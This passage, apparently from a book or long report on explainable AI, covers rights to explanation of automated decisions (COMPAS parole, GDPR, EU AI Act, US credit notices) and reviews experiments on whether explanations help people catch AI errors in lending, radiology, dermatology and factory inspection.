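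Rodríguez could see the answers on his form. Question 19 asked the evaluator whether he appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues", and the evaluator had wrongly ticked yes. But the company that sells COMPAS keeps the weights secret, so neither he nor the board could look up whether that answer affected his score.

He found out by comparing forms with other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except for question 19. Another man, who also had a "yes" on that question, was reassessed with only that answer changed, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. This didn't prove that Rodríguez's own score would fall as far, because the formula might treat the answer differently in combination with others. But it was strong evidence, better than anything the parole board had. He had in effect built a counterfactual explanation by hand. The prison could have produced a more reliable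 one by changing the answer on his own form and running the software again.

The staff member responsible for his assessment agreed in writing that the answer should change and that the board shouldn't see the old form again. Nobody rescored him, even after he filed a formal grievance. In January 2017 he went back before the board with the same "high risk" result, and this time the commissioners granted him parole anyway. We can't tell whether a correct score would have freed him six months earlier. But he had notice, a reason, the data and a successful challenge, and the mistake still stayed in his file because no one made the correction.

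### What the law requires

European law covers more of the six steps than American law does, at least on paper. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents or a contract requires the decision, but in those two cases the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee pass the score along.

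Article 15 lets people ask an organisation for the data it holds about them and for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these automated decisions. Taylor notes that lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to explanation. The Court answered much of that question in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because the agency had automatically assessed the customer's credit as too weak.

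The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to their data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so handing over a formula would not be enough. It might be enough to say how much the result would have changed with different data, which is the kind of answer Rodríguez had to work out for himself. The agency also couldn't refuse simply by citing trade secrets. It had to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the agency's interests against the customer's.

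The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for credit scoring, welfare benefits and courts. Article 13 requires developers to give the organisations that use a system enough information to interpret its output. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee and override it, though the power to override has no effect if they never use it. Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the AI's part in the decision and the decision's main elements.

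The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk rules, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. It is in a different chapter, which was due to apply from August 2026, but it covers only systems on the high-risk list, and the rules for classifying those systems were also postponed. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027.

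In the United States, the clearest duties concern credit. A lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. These must be the reasons it actually used, however complicated its model is. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must also name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. These adverse-action notices cover the first four steps fairly well.

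Americans who face other kinds of decisions often have to rely on the Constitution's guarantee of due process, as Jacobs did, and courts sometimes interpret it narrowly. Eric Loomis received a six-year sentence in Wisconsin after COMPAS rated him high risk. He argued that the score might have counted against him for being male, but the company that made COMPAS wouldn't disclose how it weighed sex. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his case in June 2017.

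Both systems are weakest at repairing wrong decisions. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but a correction doesn't automatically lead to a new decision. It would be useful to require organisations to rerun the model and reconsider the case whenever they accept that an input was wrong.

### Form letters, unused appeals and gaming

Critics of these laws point out that an organisation can obey them and still send a letter that helps nobody. The official commentary on American credit rules, for example, allows a notice to give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant's was too short. Requiring notices to state what the lender has on file, and whether a different entry would have changed the result, would help where an entry is wrong. The lender can print "missed payments: March and June" at almost no cost, and the applicant can check it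 even if nobody understands the model. The argument for more specific notices is less convincing for the rest of the letter. If the lender uses a black box, different explanation methods may give different principal reasons, and the applicant can't tell from a longer notice which to believe.

A more serious problem is that few people use their right to object. In the FTC's follow-up, half of the people who still thought their files were wrong planned to give up. Some said the error wasn't important enough, which may have been sensible, but others said they had no time. The people with the most to correct may also be the hardest to reach. In its pilot studies, the FTC found that people with low credit scores were more likely to have significant errors in their files and less likely to take part.

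Vredenburgh replies that people shouldn't have to do this work alone. When Indiana began automating its welfare system, refusal notices gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason. Previously a caseworker could have told applicants which form or signature was missing, but now they had nobody to call. An adviser who sees hundreds of cases can also notice a pattern that no single applicant could. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, for instance, people could dispute false welfare debts once campaigners had publicised how the government calculated them.

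Low appeal rates would also matter less if institutions treated each successful challenge as a possible sign of a wider fault and reviewed everyone's case, since one challenge could then lead to hundreds of corrections. The errors in Arkansas affected hundreds of people, most of whom had no part in the lawsuit. In internal emails, state officials discussed whether people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to the missing hours, until one official argued that the state should compensate them. If a state corrects only the cases of people who complain, reasons mainly help those with time, confidence or a lawyer.

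The last objection is that people who know the rules will game them. Rudin answered that a good score should reward people for becoming better risks, but this works only when the inputs cause the outcome. For inputs that don't, Vredenburgh proposes that the institution tell people what generally leads to the result it wants, instead of listing every proxy in the score. A bank would explain what helps borrowers repay, but wouldn't disclose that an old, unused account is worth a point. This protects the score from gaming, but an applicant whose old account is missing from the file wouldn't know to mention it.

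Gaming is a much weaker reason to withhold information after a decision. A woman who learns that the bank has recorded a stranger's missed payment as hers can use that knowledge to correct the mistake, but not to cheat. Wexler accepts that some methods have to stay secret, such as those for choosing whose taxes to audit, since anyone who could predict an audit could avoid it. The decisions about Rodríguez's parole and Jacobs's care didn't need to be unpredictable in that way.

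Companies also worry that rivals will copy their models. Courts already handle this in commercial disputes by letting the other side's experts see the secret under a protective order, with penalties for leaks. The maker of STRmix, a program that analyses DNA evidence, lets defendants examine its code on those terms. When Washington Monthly published Wexler's article, the company claimed to have 54% of the American market. Its developer acknowledged that the code might leak and said the company would accept the consequences.

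## Whether people catch more AI errors when they are shown reasons

A loan officer usually can't spot a missed payment wrongly listed in an applicant's file, as the applicant could, because he knows only what the file contains. The bank could show him the reasons behind an AI model's recommendation in the hope that he would override more of its mistakes. Researchers have tested this idea in dozens of experiments, and on average the reasons have made very little difference.

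Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles that measured how often people chose the right answer. People who received AI advice with an explanation did clearly better than people who received no help, with an effect size of 0.52. But they did only slightly better than people who received AI advice without an explanation, with an effect size of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

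The effect size here is Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 moderate. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means that a randomly chosen person from the better group scores higher than one from the other group about 64% of the time. At 0.09 the figure is between 52% and 53%, close to the 50% expected if the groups did not differ.

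### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

Suppose loan officers decide 65% of applications correctly on their own, 76% with a model's recommendation, and 77% with the recommendation and an explanation. The recommendation adds 11 percentage points and the explanation adds only 1. A company that sells explanation software could still truthfully advertise a 12-point improvement by comparing officers who use it with officers working alone.

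The small benefit in Haag's second comparison may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment and selective reporting. Explanations added 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, and the latter was not statistically significant. When Haag removed only the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and its confidence interval included zero.

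The type of explanation didn't clearly matter either. The estimated effect was 0.11 for feature attributions and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, but the difference between types could easily be due to chance. An earlier paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), covered nine articles and found no detectable effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's predictions. The newer analysis had three times as much evidence and found a very small effect.

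Most of the explanations in Haag's studies were post-hoc, so these averages are weak evidence about white-box models. Haag also measured only accuracy, which can hide changes in how often people follow good and bad advice. Some single experiments report results separately for cases where the AI was wrong.

### People and AI against the better of the two

In the example, the model alone is right 80% of the time and officers using it are right 77% of the time, so a bank might also ask whether it needs the officers at all. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) made this comparison across 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (an effect size of 0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to the second comparison.

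It mattered much more who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same screen layout and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
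| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Some researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, it would be hard for explanations to help in lending. A bank usually adopts a model because it predicts better than the officers do, and people's overrides tend to make decisions worse when the model is the better predictor.

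Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, which writes text or makes images, using 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the human researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying figures may be wrong.

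*AutoAnalysis* also reports that AI improved people's performance more in experiments that included explanations. The improvement was measured against people who had no AI, and the experiments with explanations may have used better AI or different tasks, so the finding can't show what the explanations added to the advice. The researchers treat it as exploratory.

### Learning which explanations to trust

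*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, December 2025) proposed a more hopeful reading of the experiments in the 2024 review. The typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never told them whether their answers were right. People in such a study have no way to learn what an explanation looks like when the AI is wrong. A loan officer who found out whether each loan was repaid might notice, for example, that the model is usually wrong when the main reason given is the applicant's short time in their job.

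In experiments with explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. They did better by 0.30 when the experiment included both explanations and feedback. Feedback made no detectable difference without explanations, which suggests that people need something in the advice to learn from.

The positive figure is uncertain, though. Its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, and it rests on 24 effect sizes, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none of them randomly assigned who received it, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways that helped people. Berger and colleagues called learning "crucial" in the title of that first version, but the analysis published by Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) is titled *Human learning is an understudied but promising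 lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which is closer to what the evidence supports.

Lenders would also struggle to provide such feedback. A bank may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and it never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. It could let officers practise on old loans with known outcomes, but those loans went only to people it accepted. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

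Another experiment gives a reason to doubt that feedback is enough. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to judge either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o and found out after each case whether they were right. A quarter saw only the prediction. The others also read an explanation in one of three styles: neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

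The explanations didn't significantly change accuracy. People with neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction, and much of the increase across the explanation groups seems to have come from cases where the AI was wrong. This is a real example of the persuasive explanation in the first section's table. About 30% of the people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who read persuasive explanations, although that gap could be due to chance.

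Marusich and colleagues gave each person six practice cases and 20 real ones, so people might have learned more over a longer period. Because everyone received feedback, we also can't tell from the experiment whether feedback helped. The experiment does show that people can receive both explanations and feedback and still catch no more errors.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

Rudin's supporters could blame these results on post-hoc explanations and expect people to do better with a model they can read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some could see the formula and others saw only its predictions. Everyone got the same prediction for a given apartment, so any difference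 in their answers had to come from how the model was presented.

The shortest version of the formula used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and it added $350,000 for each bathroom. The researchers showed people a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone, so its prediction was far too high, and anyone who could see the formula could work out why.

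People who saw the short formula were better at guessing what it would predict, so they did understand it. But people who could see the model's workings corrected this mistake less than people who saw a black box. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail distracted people from the apartment itself. They found the same result in a second experiment with prices closer to the American average.

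A third experiment, in which people estimated the apartment's price themselves before they saw the model, did not find that people who saw the formula were worse at correcting the model's mistake. In the fourth, some people saw a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula again did worse at correcting the mistake when there was no message, but the difference disappeared when there was one.

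The participants in the apartment study weren't experts in the subject and had to price one home after another, unlike the researchers who spotted the asthma rule. A readable model can therefore distract the people who use it even when it helps those who inspect it. Bank officers may catch more mistakes if they see a note that "few past applicants had this combination of facts" than if they see the scorecard beside every recommendation.

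### What it costs to check

Overreliance can look like laziness or a quirk of human psychology. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that it is often a choice, even if people don't make it consciously. People weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain from being right. In its simplest form, the idea is that a person checks when

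chance that the AI is wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of checking

Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time, and a loan officer loses $50 of his bonus for each mistake he lets through. A check that always finds the mistake is then worth $10 to him on average. If the check takes 20 minutes and he values his time at $36 an hour, it costs him $12, so he accepts the recommendation without checking. An explanation that cuts the check to five minutes lowers the cost to $3, which makes checking worthwhile. If the explanation takes 20 minutes to read and assess, checking still costs $12 and is not worthwhile.

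Vasconcelos and colleagues think that many earlier experiments used explanations that didn't make the AI's answers easier to check. In one, an AI estimated the calories in a photographed meal and explained its answer by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking that list takes about as much effort as estimating the total, so it's unsurprising that people go on trusting the AI.

Five studies tested this account by having people look for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed wrong advice as often with explanations as without. In harder mazes, explanations reduced this overreliance, especially when they were easier to understand. People also followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer paid more. They valued explanations more when the explanations were easy to follow or the mazes were difficult.

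These results are some of the most useful in the field because the researchers made checking easier or harder and measured the effect. They also contradict the idea that people can't help relying too much on a machine. But few high-stakes decisions are as easy to check as a route out of a maze.

The account also implies that checking becomes less worthwhile as AI improves. If the bank's model becomes right 95% of the time, a check is worth only $2.50 to the officer, so he stops checking even with the five-minute explanation. His choice is reasonable given what he is paid for. But the bank can no longer count on him to catch the mistakes the model makes in the other 5% of cases, and some of those mistakes may be much more serious than a lost bonus.

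### Law school questions and visual puzzles

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found one of the larger benefits from explanations, as well as a task where explanations made no difference. They gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, each with an answer from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six of the answers were right and four were wrong. Some students saw only the answer, while others also saw the AI's probabilities for each option, an explanation by a human expert, or an explanation by the language model.

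| What students saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 percentage points. They made students more likely to follow right answers and to correct wrong ones. The students who saw these explanations were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%.

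Most of the 24-point gain, though, came from students following the AI's right answers more often. They did so 26.7 points more often, and the AI was right on six tenths of the questions, so this accounts for 16 of the 24 points. The other 8 came from correcting its wrong answers. Even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

Cohen and colleagues also gave 100 other students visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a grid. Students without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and nothing shown alongside the AI's answer made a significant difference. Students who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

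In a smaller experiment, 27 students first solved similar puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their own answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they read the explanation. If a bank's officers said in a survey that explanations made them more confident in their decisions, that would not show that their decisions had improved.

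The LSAT result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because each group had only 20 students. The two tasks also used different AI models, and one may have written better explanations. Cohen and colleagues say their experiments can't isolate the cause of the difference between the tasks' results.

### Whether being able to verify the answer explains the pattern

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that describing how the AI reached the answer isn't enough. This accounts for many of the results. A student can check each step of an LSAT explanation against the passage. But a paragraph about a pupil's study hours and his parents' education can't show whether he passed the course, however well it describes the prediction. The apartment formula likewise showed people how the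 model calculated the price, but not what the apartment was worth.

The visual puzzle result is harder to explain, because the answers were verifiable in principle and the explanations still didn't help. If an explanation says that each row contains one more triangle than the row above, a student can check this against the grid. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning a verbal explanation back into shapes takes extra effort. If so, the result is compatible with the account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which an explanation has to make checking easy, not just possible.

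The expert explanations raise another difficulty because they dealt with the same LSAT questions and passages, so students should have been able to check them too. Yet the language model's explanations led to significantly higher accuracy. Students also rated the language model's explanations as clearer, so they may have been easier to check. But deciding that an explanation was easy to check only after seeing that it worked would be too convenient. The maze studies avoid this problem because the researchers set the difficulty in advance. Similar experiments with loan files or medical records would be a much better test than more comparisons between unrelated tasks.

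If the account is right, a loan officer faces much the same limit as an applicant who challenges a refusal. He can't verify a prediction about the future, but he can check some of the facts behind it, for example by comparing reported missed payments with the applicant's bank statements or by phoning her. Explanations should therefore help him catch errors in the data much more often than errors in the prediction. Most experiments don't test this, because participants have only the facts on the screen and can't discover that one is false.

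### Reasons that look unfair

People may also use an explanation to judge whether the AI is being fair. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) studied this with an AI that predicted people's occupations from short biographies. The explanations highlighted the words that influenced each prediction. They didn't help participants tell right predictions from wrong ones, but changed which predictions participants overrode.

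Participants reacted to how the AI's reasons looked. They overrode more of the recommendations that matched gender stereotypes when the highlighted words were irrelevant to the job and clearly associated with gender. When the words seemed relevant to the job, participants relied on the AI in ways that reinforced its stereotyped mistakes.

This matters for lending because a model can discriminate through inputs that look sensible. A loan officer would probably object to "sex: female" as a reason for refusal, but might accept "two years without paid work", even if that input mostly penalised women who had taken time off to raise children. To find this problem, someone has to compare the model's results for men and women across many applications, because an explanation of one refusal doesn't show the pattern.

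### Thinking before seeing the advice

Because people often don't check the AI's advice, some researchers have tried to make them think for themselves first. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that did this with "cognitive forcing functions", such as making people wait before they could see the AI's explanation. As a result, people followed the AI's advice less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right.

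Whether that trade is worth making depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 80% of the time, forced thinking reduces errors only if it lowers the rate at which officers follow wrong advice by more than four times as much as it lowers the rate at which they follow right advice. The required ratio rises as the AI becomes more accurate, so forced thinking suits a mediocre model better than an excellent one, unless the mistakes it prevents are much more serious than the ones it causes.

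The third apartment experiment is more encouraging about one version of this remedy, in which people commit to their own answer before they see the model's. But in the staged experiment with visual puzzles, when the AI disagreed with students' initial answers, the least confident students switched to its answer 82% of the time and the most confident 36%. Confidence in an early answer can protect people from bad advice, but it can also make them ignore good advice, and these students had solved only 37% of the puzzles alone.

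Participants in Buçinca's experiment did best with the versions of the system that made them think, but they liked and trusted those versions least. A hospital or bank that chooses software by asking staff which version they prefer could easily pick the one with which they miss more errors.

It may be better to ask people for extra thought only when the AI's confidence is low. Using existing answers from the puzzle study, Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate decisions would have been if the system had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and had otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when the students saw the same probabilities and made every decision themselves. The rule still needs a test with new people. It also depends on the AI's confidence being lower when it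 is likely to be wrong. On the LSAT questions, the language model often gave a very high probability to an incorrect answer, and a rule like this would have accepted those answers without consulting a person.

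## What happened when professionals were given reasons

Most of the people in those experiments were students or online workers with no special knowledge of the task. A radiologist or an experienced loan officer might benefit more from an explanation, because they can compare it with what they already know. Researchers have tested this with doctors, factory workers, fraud analysts and the staff of a fashion company. Some of these professionals made far fewer mistakes when they saw reasons, while others made just as many or more.

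### Circuit boards and chest x-rays

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, report some of the most favourable results. In their first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had a fault such as a missing component. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI score from 0 to 100, with scores below 90 indicating a possible fault. Some randomly chosen workers also saw a heatmap that coloured the places where the AI had detected possible faults.

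In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists each looked at 50 chest x-rays and decided whether a lung lesion was visible. Seven of the x-rays showed one. Again, everyone saw the AI's score, and some also saw a heatmap.

The published rates imply that the AI was wrong about five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 x-rays. They also show roughly how many mistakes the average person made:

| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Total mistakes |
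|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, score only (200 boards) | 0.7 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
| Factory, score and heatmap (200 boards) | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Radiology, score only (50 x-rays) | 2.1 | 12.4 | 14.5 |
| Radiology, score and heatmap (50 x-rays) | 2.5 | 8.1 | 10.5 |

Factory workers who saw heatmaps made about three mistakes, compared with thirteen for those who saw only the AI's score and five for the AI alone. The workers with heatmaps were no slower, taking about five seconds per board.

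Almost all of this improvement came from workers accepting the AI's advice when it was right. Workers with heatmaps also overruled more of its wrong predictions, 96.9% compared with 86.4%, but that difference comes from only five boards.

The radiologists' results are less encouraging. Those with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without. They made fewer mistakes overall only because they also overruled far fewer of its correct predictions. Both groups found about 90% of lesions, so the benefit was fewer false alarms.

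The AI alone would have made five mistakes on the x-rays, half as many as the radiologists with heatmaps. But two of those mistakes were missed lesions, out of seven lesions in total, while the average radiologist missed fewer than one. A hospital that worries more about missed lesions than false alarms could reasonably prefer the radiologists.

### Why a heatmap can be checked by looking

A factory worker who sees a coloured patch can compare that spot with the same spot on the picture of the faultless board. He can see whether a component is missing without knowing how the AI works. If the two spots look the same, the AI has probably raised a false alarm. If he sees only a score of 70, he has to search the whole board.

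This fits the idea that an explanation helps when it lets a person verify the answer. The benefit also doesn't seem to depend much on expertise. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy (which gives faulty and faultless boards equal weight) by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 points for the Siemens workers.

A lung lesion is harder to verify because the radiologist still has to judge whether the shadow highlighted by the heatmap is a lesion, and the colour may make a harmless shadow look more suspicious.

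Nobody told the participants in either experiment how accurate the AI was, so we can't tell how much of the benefit a single sentence about accuracy would have provided. A worker who knew that the AI was right about 195 boards in 200 might have rejected less of its good advice even without a heatmap. Faults and lesions also appeared in 14% of the images, which is more often than they would at work.

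### A biased model that gave itself away

Heatmaps helped much less in a randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including lab results and a chest x-ray, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

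Each participant saw two cases without AI and six with it. In three of those six, the predictions came from an ordinary model, and in the other three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the x-ray the model had used.

Without AI, participants were right 73% of the time. Adding the average changes to that figure gives:

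| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model therefore caused about eleven extra mistakes in every hundred judgements, and heatmaps prevented about two of them. That benefit could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even with a 7.2-point improvement, participants would have done better without the AI.

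These heatmaps contained good evidence that something was wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that predicted a high chance of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted bones, because bone density reveals a person's age. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so a doctor who understood the heatmap had good reason to ignore the prediction. Jabbour says the difficulty is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

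Another reason the factory heatmaps worked better is that they marked suspected faults, so a worker who checked the marked spot was also doing his job. A doctor who notices that the AI relied on bones learns that its prediction is worthless, but she still doesn't know whether the patient has pneumonia. She has to start again and ignore the prediction, which is hard once she has seen it.

Participants also saw only three predictions from biased models, mixed with three ordinary ones. A developer who looked at hundreds of heatmaps from the same model would be much more likely to notice the bones. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on doctors to catch a biased model one patient at a time, but weak evidence against hospitals using heatmaps to test a model before buying it.

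Heatmaps can also add very little when the AI isn't biased. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% after a heatmap was added. The gain from the heatmap, about one more correct scan for every five surgeons, was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they assessed, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

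### True descriptions, wrong diagnoses

Language models can now describe an x-ray in words, which many doctors prefer to a heatmap. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested whether such descriptions help. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest x-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each saw 80 x-rays for which an AI had suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and said whether they agreed. The suggestion came alone for 20 x-rays, with a heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right.

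Three experienced radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. An explanation can be largely correct even when the diagnosis is wrong. For example, it might accurately describe a white patch at the base of the left lung but attribute it to bleeding when the patient has pneumonia.

Averaged over all the cases, no type of explanation made a significant difference. The effect depended on whether the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the suggestion. When right suggestions came with good explanations and wrong ones with poor explanations, text and heatmap together raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points compared with no explanation. When a wrong suggestion came with a good explanation, or a right one with a poor explanation, heatmaps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

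When the AI was wrong, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and heatmaps together, and 6.2 points less accurate than with heatmaps alone. If the text accompanying a wrong suggestion was relatively accurate, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they saw no explanation. Text also helped by keeping people from rejecting right suggestions that came with poor explanations. Both results suggest that participants responded to the text without using it to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

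If developers make the descriptions more accurate without improving the diagnoses, doctors may accept more wrong diagnoses, because more of them will come with true and convincing descriptions.

Participants didn't notice the danger. On average, they ranked the AI with written explanations first and the one with heatmaps last, below the AI that gave no explanation. They also thought the heatmap version was 17% less accurate than the text version, although both used the same network and were equally accurate. Written explanations also slowed participants down, to about 43 seconds per x-ray from 36 with the suggestion alone.

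### Doctors and language models in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have used explanations from larger language models. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 153 primary care doctors with 623 members of the public. Each member of the public saw 12 photographs and had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others saw a heatmap, similar photographs or an explanation written by GPT-4V.

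| Change in the public's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Written explanations helped the most overall, but only because the AI was right five times out of six. They added 4.8 points when it was right and took away 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a weaker AI, the explanations would stop helping overall once its accuracy fell to about 58%. The average gain also doesn't help a person with melanoma whom the AI has wrongly reassured. MIT IMES's summary of the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

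The doctors had a harder task than the public. They had to look at a photograph and type in up to three possible skin diseases. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. According to Xu and colleagues, unlike the public, the doctors weren't misled by wrong advice. The prediction without an explanation helped them most. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, a report on the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, gives the same result.

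This is weak evidence that medical training protects doctors from bad explanations, because doctors who are right about only one photograph in nine have few correct answers that the AI could make them change. In Jabbour's study, where clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own, wrong advice made them much less accurate. Even the doctors in Xu's study did worse on the cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis.

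The most favourable recent result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning.

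Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the short answer. The 7.2-point difference amounts to about 1.4 more correct diagnoses per radiologist.

But GPT-4's advice was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step. It was right about 16 of the 20 patients, compared with 15 when it gave a short answer. A radiologist who simply copied the advice would therefore have gained one patient, which is most of the 7.2-point gap (about 1.4 patients). That gap was also no longer statistically significant after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for differences between the radiologists, such as their experience. The study shows that asking a language model to reason can lead to better decisions, but not that reading the reasoning helped the radiologists catch mistakes. To test that,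 researchers would need to give all the radiologists the same diagnoses and show the reasoning to only some of them.

### Three versions of one experiment

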